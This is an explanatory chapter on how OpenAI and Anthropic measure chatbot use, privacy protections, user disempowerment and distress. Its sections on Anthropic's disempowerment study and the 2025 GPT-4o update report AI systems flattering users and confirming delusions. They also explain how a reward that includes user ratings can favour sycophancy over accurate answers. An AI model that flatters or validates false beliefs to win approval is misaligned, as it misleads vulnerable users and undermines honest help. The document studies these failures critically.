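OpenAI Signals, launched in February 2026, publishes only numbers, so OpenAI can offer the kind of guarantee that Clio lacks. The data dictionary for the first version describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from adults on consumer plans. A language model answers fixed questions about each message, such as whether the message relates to work ("rewrite this HR complaint" does, "does ice reduce pimples?" doesn't) and whether the user is asking for information, having ChatGPT do a task, or expressing something. Marta's request would count as work, writing and "doing". OpenAI publishes the share of messages in each category and ranks countries and US states by messages per person.

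In its launch report, OpenAI (2026) says it publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups. With a size threshold alone, readers can sometimes work out the hidden figures. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published table shows 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium but hides the "high" category because it is too small. Readers can subtract to find that exactly one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic accepts that this is sometimes possible with its data, and counts it as a privacy harm only if it exposes a person or organisation.

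Differential privacy closes this gap by adding noise to the counts themselves. The definition compares the results OpenAI might publish with a given message in the data to those it might publish without it. For every set of possible results S, it requires

Pr(result in S, with the message) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without it) + δ

and the same with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means that a reader can learn less about the message from the result. δ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that break the limit. In the first version of Signals, ε was 2 and δ was 1/N, where N is the number of messages that users in the sample sent in the period.

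Suppose the sample contains 40 messages from one region about writing, including Marta's. A neighbour who knew about the other 39 could tell from an exact count whether Marta's was in the sample. So OpenAI draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the count. For a single count with ε = 2 and δ = 1/100,000, a standard deviation of 2 is just enough. If the draw is +1.6, the noisy count is 41.6, which is about 1.7 times as likely if the true count is 40 as if it is 39. A neighbour who began with a 50% suspicion should now be about 63% sure. Leaving δ aside, ε = 2 does limit this ratio, but the limit is fairly loose: it allows up to e², or about 7.4, which would raise the suspicion from 50% to 88%.

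Signals needs more noise than this because one message can appear in up to 21 of its tables, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each. The combined effect of a message is therefore

√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

and the noise must grow in proportion, to a standard deviation of about 14 messages. OpenAI then reduces it, because drawing a random sample already makes it uncertain whether a given message was included. Even 14 messages out of 100,000 is only 0.014 percentage points, less than the rounding in the published figures. For a topic with 50 sampled messages from a small state, however, noise of that size would shift the count by more than a quarter. OpenAI warns that its finer breakdowns are less precise.

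The guarantee protects each message separately. If the sample included ten of Marta's messages, the limit on what a reader could learn about all ten together would be almost useless. In practice, the small size of the sample protects her. With more than a billion users and 100,000 sampled messages, only about one user in 10,000 has a message in the data in any month.

### What the published figures show

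Anthropic publishes its main usage statistics in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work and other purposes. The measures changed considerably over three editions in 2026.

| Edition | Data | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Task complexity, user and AI skills, Claude's autonomy, its success, and the purpose of the conversation |
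| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | How results differ between new and experienced users |
| June 2026 | Continuous sampling, with hourly patterns | What each conversation produces, and a survey linked to usage |

Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks in its January report, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. In just over half of Claude.ai conversations, people worked through a task with Claude, learned something or got feedback, rather than handing the task over.

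The March edition drew on a million conversations. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic allowed for differences in task, model and country. People may learn to use Claude better over time, but those who get poor results may also give up before six months, leaving a more successful group. Anthropic also measures success without asking users whether the answer worked. Anthropic (2026) explains in the January edition that it produces such measures by asking Claude questions about the transcripts.

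Until June, each edition used a sample from a single week, which could be unrepresentative. According to Anthropic's June edition, tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week would have overstated how often people use Claude for tax help, while the February sample missed the peak. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m., and requests for advice about sleep peak at around 5 a.m. Continuous sampling lets Anthropic distinguish these cycles from lasting changes, as anyone monitoring AI's influence needs to do.

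The survey is the more important addition because it covers things that conversation logs don't contain. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to as many as 20 of their sessions from May and June 2026. About 9,700 people remained after it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, and 10% thought it likely that they would lose their jobs. Those who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects.

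Enthusiasts may delegate more work to AI, so this doesn't show that delegating makes people optimistic. Anthropic found that how long people had used Claude didn't explain the pattern, but length of use is a weak measure of enthusiasm. 68% of survey respondents also said they learn more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as others. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills without noticing.

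The respondents are also an unusual group. About 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Another 23% are managers, and only 12% are women.

In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June 2026 as its last update, but the company has continued to publish separate studies. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a November study of 207,049 research-related sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time.

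OpenAI updates Signals more often. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), dates from 26 October and covers July 2024 to September 2026. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the tables under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution.

The data first covered individual countries in any detail in August. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it. Making or analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. These figures show where ChatGPT is spreading and to whom, which helps in deciding where to look for effects, but they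 don't measure the effects themselves.

### Who and what the figures leave out

Each company can count only its own users, and the two groups differ. Women make up 12% of Anthropic's linked survey respondents. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that by 2025, ChatGPT had about as many users with typically feminine names as with typically masculine ones. One figure comes from a survey and the other from first names, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. Neither company's data represents AI use in general, and the two datasets can't be added together because one counts conversations and the other counts messages.

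Both also leave out some users. Signals excludes business and education accounts, the coding tool Codex, users with a declared age under 18, and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. OpenAI acknowledges that Signals therefore understates use at work and in education. Signals also cannot show how teenagers use ChatGPT, although they are among the users parents and regulators worry about most. People who opt out may be those with the most sensitive conversations.

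The choice of categories affects what readers can learn as much as the choice of users does. In the first Signals data dictionary, OpenAI's classifier gives messages about relationships and personal reflection their own label, but the published tables merge them with greetings, games and role play under "self-expression". Readers therefore cannot tell whether more people are confiding in ChatGPT, although OpenAI has the data to work it out. The tables also combine messages about health, fitness and beauty with tutoring and how-to advice under "practical guidance", and politics has no label of its own. Clio is more flexible because analysts can ask any question about the conversations, and Anthropic has used it to study conversations that may distort users' beliefs and choices. But Anthropic decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

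A model also grades the conversations, and it makes systematic mistakes. In its guidance for interpreting Clio's output, Anthropic warns that Claude tends to find a problem whenever a question presupposes one. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", or agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This is partly because Clio's prompt encourages descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. It also notes that the original accuracy tests covered only topics, so the 94% figure doesn't measure how well Claude judges a user's feelings or its own behaviour.

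Until 2026 outsiders had to take such results on trust. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot that changed this a little. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study that used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to analyze about 250,000 conversations. The contracts let the researchers publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and material that might help people break its rules.

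The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. A company might not have asked how often people delegate them. But the result depends on how Claude classified tasks, and the researchers could not read any conversations to check the classifications.

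None of the groups could run the tool themselves either. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, ran the studies on its own servers, and reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. In each study, it removed or edited clusters covering about 3% to 4% of conversations, mostly to hide how users had evaded its safeguards, and gave reasons each time. It also withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

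The researchers first tested their questions on the public WildChat dataset, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic has released the cluster data from all three studies, so others can dispute the interpretation, but no outsider has the access needed to check whether the clusters match the conversations.

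### The surveillance objection

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that summarises millions of private conversations for social research could do the same for a police force. Their account of how Anthropic uses Clio for safety work illustrates the concern. For this work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

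Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics, voting and democratic participation, then used Clio to group them into clusters. Staff reviewed the clusters and removed some accounts, mostly for campaigning tasks that Anthropic's rules forbid. A government with access to the same logs could use this method to search for criticism of its leaders. At 2024 prices, the analysis would cost about $490 per million conversations. Secret police forces once had to pay large numbers of people to read letters, which limited how many they could read.

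Anthropic replies that it restricts who can see the results, limits what data it collects and how long it keeps them, and does not automatically ban users based on Clio's clusters. According to the 2024 paper, Clio also does not support analysis by geography. Tamkin and colleagues also argue that the techniques were already widespread, that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI, and that describing the tool openly is better than building it in secret. They consulted civil society groups, whose concerns included government access to the data.

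Some of this is persuasive. Clio doesn't give Anthropic any conversations it didn't already have, and an analyst who sees only the title of Marta's cluster learns far less about her than a human reviewer who reads her chat would. Publishing the design also let Annamalai and colleagues find a weakness in it.

However, these safeguards are company policies that the company can change. The 2024 paper presented the lack of geographic analysis as a protection, but the Economic Index now reports how people use Claude in every US state. There may be good reasons for the change, and reporting usage by state is far from identifying dissidents, but it shows how quickly a company can drop such a limit.

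The technical protections don't address this threat either. Differential privacy limits what readers of OpenAI's tables can learn about a message, but OpenAI still has the message. The threat model that Anthropic gave the Imperial team likewise assumes an outsider working from published data, and explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the tool. Deleting logs early is the surest protection against a government that can compel a provider to hand them over, but it would also prevent researchers from studying slow changes in the same users.

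## Measuring harmful reliance in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Statistics on topics and tasks describe how people use a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its influence more directly, using Clio to look for conversations in which Claude might distort what people believe, what they judge to be right, or what they do. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors were at the University of Toronto.

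### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. This definition doesn't depend on how much money or freedom the person has, so a prisoner who understands his circumstances and judges and acts by his own values would not count as disempowered.

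The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she might know what lives there but give in to pressure she doesn't notice and adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, which distorts her value judgment. Or she might understand the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the chatbot to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment misstates her position, her action is distorted even though her beliefs and values are intact. The definition doesn't depend on whether the forest should be cleared, so a chatbot that pressured a supporter of the project into opposing it would disempower that supporter just as much.

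Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Deferring to an expert doesn't count either, unless it leads to one of the three distortions.

Applying this definition requires knowing what a person values, which is seldom clear from a transcript. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. The potential for disempowerment is always present, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interest. The researchers count disempowerment as "actualized" only when the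 conversation contains signs of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

The rating for distortion potential in beliefs depends mostly on whether Claude corrects or endorses a false claim. For value judgments and actions, it depends largely on how much the user hands over to Claude. Someone who has Claude write every message to her boyfriend can get a high rating for action distortion potential even if each message says exactly what she means.

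Sharma and colleagues also rate four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. They rate how much the user treats Claude as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it in daily life, and is vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis or social isolation.

### How Claude rated the conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations, drawn at random from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, which Sharma and colleagues don't want Claude to empower. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales,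 and looked for signs of actual disempowerment where the potential for it was at least moderate.

To check the first step, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Haiku discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. Correcting for that loss would raise a rate of 0.076% to only about 0.086%.

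The check on Opus is much more limited. One person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Counting ratings within one level as agreement is lenient on a four-level scale. It treats a "severe" rating from Opus and a "moderate" rating from the person as agreement, although Opus found moderate reality distortion potential about five times as often as severe.

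False positives are the bigger worry, as with any rare harm. Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false cases. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out a 1% error rate. The true rate could therefore be far below the published one, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

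With a single labeller, it is also unclear whether a second person would have agreed. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well language models support people in crisis, shows that trained people can agree well on one question about a conversation and hardly at all on another. Clinicians' agreement was about 0.03 when they rated conversations turn by turn, and 0.64 when they used a rubric to rate only the final reply in the same conversations, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

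Some of the criteria are debatable too. Opus is instructed to treat disagreement from the user as a sign of independent judgment, which lowers the severity. But in a later analysis of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where users pushed back against Claude and 9% of those where they didn't. So a user who argues Claude out of a sensible caution could look more independent than one who accepts it. Opus is also instructed to check whether the user is disputing the distorted claim itself, which partly addresses this problem.

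### Rates, topics and scale

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives approximate rates for every level.

| Scale | Example of the severe level | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | User systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
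| Action distortion potential | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | User is in acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | User says they don't know who they are without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | User cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
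| Authority projection | User submits completely to Claude's wisdom | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

In the last row, severe cases are more than twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd. Opus also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users put themselves above Claude, for instance by making it call them "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it flagged on this scale.

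Disempowerment potential is most common in conversations about personal topics. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounts for around 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. A chatbot with a smaller share of programmers could have a higher rate even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

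To show what small percentages mean at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential

100,000,000 × 0.3% = 300,000 with severe user vulnerability

The arithmetic is right, but the result includes any classifier errors and depends on applying Claude's rates to a chatbot with other users and perhaps another model. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers. The result also counts conversations instead of people, so 76,000 a day could come from the same 76,000 people every day or from about 28 million people who each have one such conversation in a year.

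In one group of flagged conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Such agreement was the most common source of reality distortion potential, while outright fabrication was rare. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. In another group, Claude wrote the full text of romantic messages and advised users when to send them, and users came back for the next instruction. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for such responses and accepted them with little resistance.

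Opus flagged signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and then expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people may never return to the chat to say what happened. But this assumes that false positives are negligible, and the researchers tuned these classifiers on only a handful of real examples. Regret is also an uncertain sign of distortion, since someone may regret a sincere message because the reply was unkind.

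### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used them to study the trend over time. They had Opus apply the same criteria to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% by November. Signs of actual reality distortion peaked at about 1% in August and then partly receded.

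These rates are much higher than those in the main sample, probably because people tend to rate conversations that went especially well or badly. Only the direction of the trend can say anything about Claude's use in general, and it has several possible explanations:

- **New models.** The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it unfolded over several months, whereas a change caused only by the models should have appeared almost at once.
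- **A shift towards personal topics.** High-risk topics did become more common, but the rates also rose within those topics.
- **More openness.** People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or asking it for advice.
- **Different people giving feedback.** More vulnerable users may have started rating conversations.
- **Fewer complaints about basic failures.** As models improved, these complaints may have declined, leaving a larger share for everything else.

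The published approval figures allow a rough test of the last explanation, that people had fewer failures to complain about. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If nothing else had changed, the flagged share would have grown by about 11% (83.7 / 75.7). That is too little to explain a sharp increase, although the mix of people giving positive ratings could also have changed.

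Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude. If so, the increase is more likely to come from changes in what people ask Claude to do or in who gives feedback than from Claude becoming more sycophantic.

Independent evidence makes it more plausible that people's use of chatbots really changed. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. This became more common between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from two public datasets, and a similar trend appeared in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. The donated data follow individuals over time, so a change in who clicks the thumbs buttons cannot explain the trend there. This is the closest thing to a replication, but 52 volunteers are a small group, and people who ask a chatbot to decide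 something are not necessarily harmed by its answer. The volunteers were often unaware of how much they asked chatbots to settle such questions, and were dissatisfied when they found out.

### Why users liked the flagged conversations

For all three kinds of disempowerment, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than the average of 79.8%. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so low ratings from frustrated programmers don't fully explain it. They note that people rated whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer.

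Part of the result may come from the definition. Opus gives higher ratings when users accept what Claude tells them without objecting, and people who don't object are probably more satisfied. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but Opus often identified those cases by expressions of regret, which almost guarantees low approval. Approval was also low for actual value judgment distortion, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had found no genuine example of it when they checked the classifier. The more informative result is that approval was still above average among people who had apparently adopted false beliefs, so their satisfaction gave no sign of a problem.

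This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots, and a model trained to win approval could learn to flatter, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. They generated 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the preference model didn't strongly encourage such answers, but didn't discourage them either.

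In one example from this test, a divorcing father writes that his eight-year-old daughter has thrown her homework on the floor and is crying in her room, and asks what to do tonight. Both answers tell him to sit with her and not to punish her for screaming at him. The first, labelled disempowering, also tells him to forget the homework tonight and find a therapist. The second says that he knows his daughter best and asks what feels right to him. The preference model scored the first answer higher (1.85 against 1.23), and many parents in his position would probably prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues concede that their grader sometimes distinguished between answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

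### From transcripts to effects on people

Even perfect classification would not show whether Claude caused harm. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years before he told Claude, and might have found the same encouragement in an online forum. Claude's agreement could have made things worse, but researchers cannot tell from the transcript what would have happened without it. The link between vulnerability and disempowerment potential does not establish cause either. Opus also rated both from the same text, so a conversation that seemed troubled overall could have received higher ratings for both.

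*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues. People who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect. A correlation between heavier use and worse outcomes may therefore not mean that the use caused them.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of value judgment distortion, and they rightly don't treat this as good news. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments moved in the intended direction, and the effect was stronger two weeks later. Discussions with a control chatbot produced no change. The participants didn't realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade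 them, so they had no reason to object in the chat. The experiment was small, and ordinary chatbots don't usually have such instructions, but it shows that people's values can shift without leaving the signs that Opus was used to detect.

Harm could also arise in the conversations that Haiku discarded. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and met more people in person, partly because they asked people rather than chatbots for help. The estimated effect on loneliness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), and participants knew which group they were in. If the effect is real, however, even an accurate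 answer about a spreadsheet can contribute to loneliness, and rating that transcript would not reveal the problem.

Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews, analysis across several sessions, and randomised trials. Anthropic has since taken a step towards asking users directly. Its *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, examined how the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users related to their use of AI. Wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This finding is a correlation, but the study includes information from outside the chat.

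A company trying to protect its reputation would be unlikely to publicise that its customers give high ratings to conversations that may mislead them, which makes Anthropic's role in the study less troubling. But the company chose the definitions, and its own models produced most of the evidence, since Claude talked to the users, selected which conversations to examine, and graded them. A shared blind spot could hide cases, while Claude's tendency to find the problem it is asked about could create false ones. *Who's in Charge?* appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but readers there could judge only the method because the conversations are private. Sharma and colleagues released their prompts, so other providers can produce comparable figures and outsiders can try the classifiers on public or donated chats. To check the 0.076% figure itself, several people would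 need to read a sample of the original conversations.

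## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and its estimates of users in distress

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might have misled them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on user ratings like these. It began withdrawing that version three days later because it flattered people. OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders know more about this launch than about most.

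### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model since launching it in May 2024. Each update includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

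OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average:

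reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × ratings score

A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.66. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model, and the ratings may still be useful for catching bad answers.

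OpenAI then checked the update in several ways, including offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results of both generally looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one of several candidate versions, which staff called HH, did especially well. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

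The people who tested the model by talking to it were less happy, and some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts say that OpenAI then trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts.

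OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

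### Why good metrics missed the problem

Ratings, preferences and return visits all measure whether people like a chatbot. Useful answers and flattery can both raise them. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs up and never change that rating, even if he loses his savings a year later. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

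OpenAI also did not test for sycophancy when deciding on launches, although its published principles for ChatGPT discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process.

Even with the right measure, a small A/B test can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of a mental health emergency in a normal week, and a new version doubles that rate. With 10,000 users on each version, the company would expect about seven cases on the old one and 14 on the new. Even if both versions had the same rate, chance would split 21 cases at least that unevenly about one time in five. Average satisfaction could meanwhile rise because thousands of users enjoyed the new version's compliments.

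Users' complaints revealed the flattery better than the metrics did, but they came from people who had noticed it and disliked it, since those who believed it had no reason to complain. In March, before HH existed as a product, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

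The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy either. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, and that Altman had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital, and three died. These cases justify looking for more, but a search by journalists cannot establish how common such crises are or which would have happened without the chatbot.

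OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as sycophancy or deception even if A/B tests looked good, give more weight to hands-on testers, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI makes these announcements, but they can't verify how it weighs a tester's doubts against a rise in daily use.

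The company also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps if people eventually tire of flattery, but some may stay satisfied because they still believe it. OpenAI still faces commercial pressure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the return rate was also one of the measures on which HH scored better.

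### Three estimates of users in distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, the technology newsletter Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

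| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the percentage of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the percentage of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

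To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation and had outside clinicians review the definitions. Its safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

That footnote is candid, but OpenAI did not publish the sample size or either error rate, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for false positives. The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose 0.07% is the raw flagged share, and the system detects 90% of real cases but wrongly flags one unaffected user in 2,000 each week. The correction for classifier errors then gives

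(0.07% − 0.05%) / (90% − 0.05%) ≈ 0.02%

which is less than a third of the published figure. If the system instead made no false accusations but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%. It also cannot find people who never mention their distress.

Counting users rather than messages makes false positives harder to avoid. If a system checks each message separately and wrongly flags one in 100,000, someone who sends 20 messages in a week has about a 0.02% chance of being wrongly flagged, while someone who sends 500 has about a 0.5% chance. Heavy users would then look more distressed than light users even if both groups were equally well.

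OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these. The warning is fair, but it means a lower figure next year would not by itself be evidence that fewer people were in distress.

### Better answers to people in distress

OpenAI released the estimates with evidence that a 3 October update to its GPT-5 model had improved ChatGPT's answers. The company measured this in three ways.

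| Area | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers, as judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The first and last columns compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, using about 1,800 answers from difficult conversations. All three measures improved. Agreement between clinicians and an automated grader is stronger evidence than either result alone.

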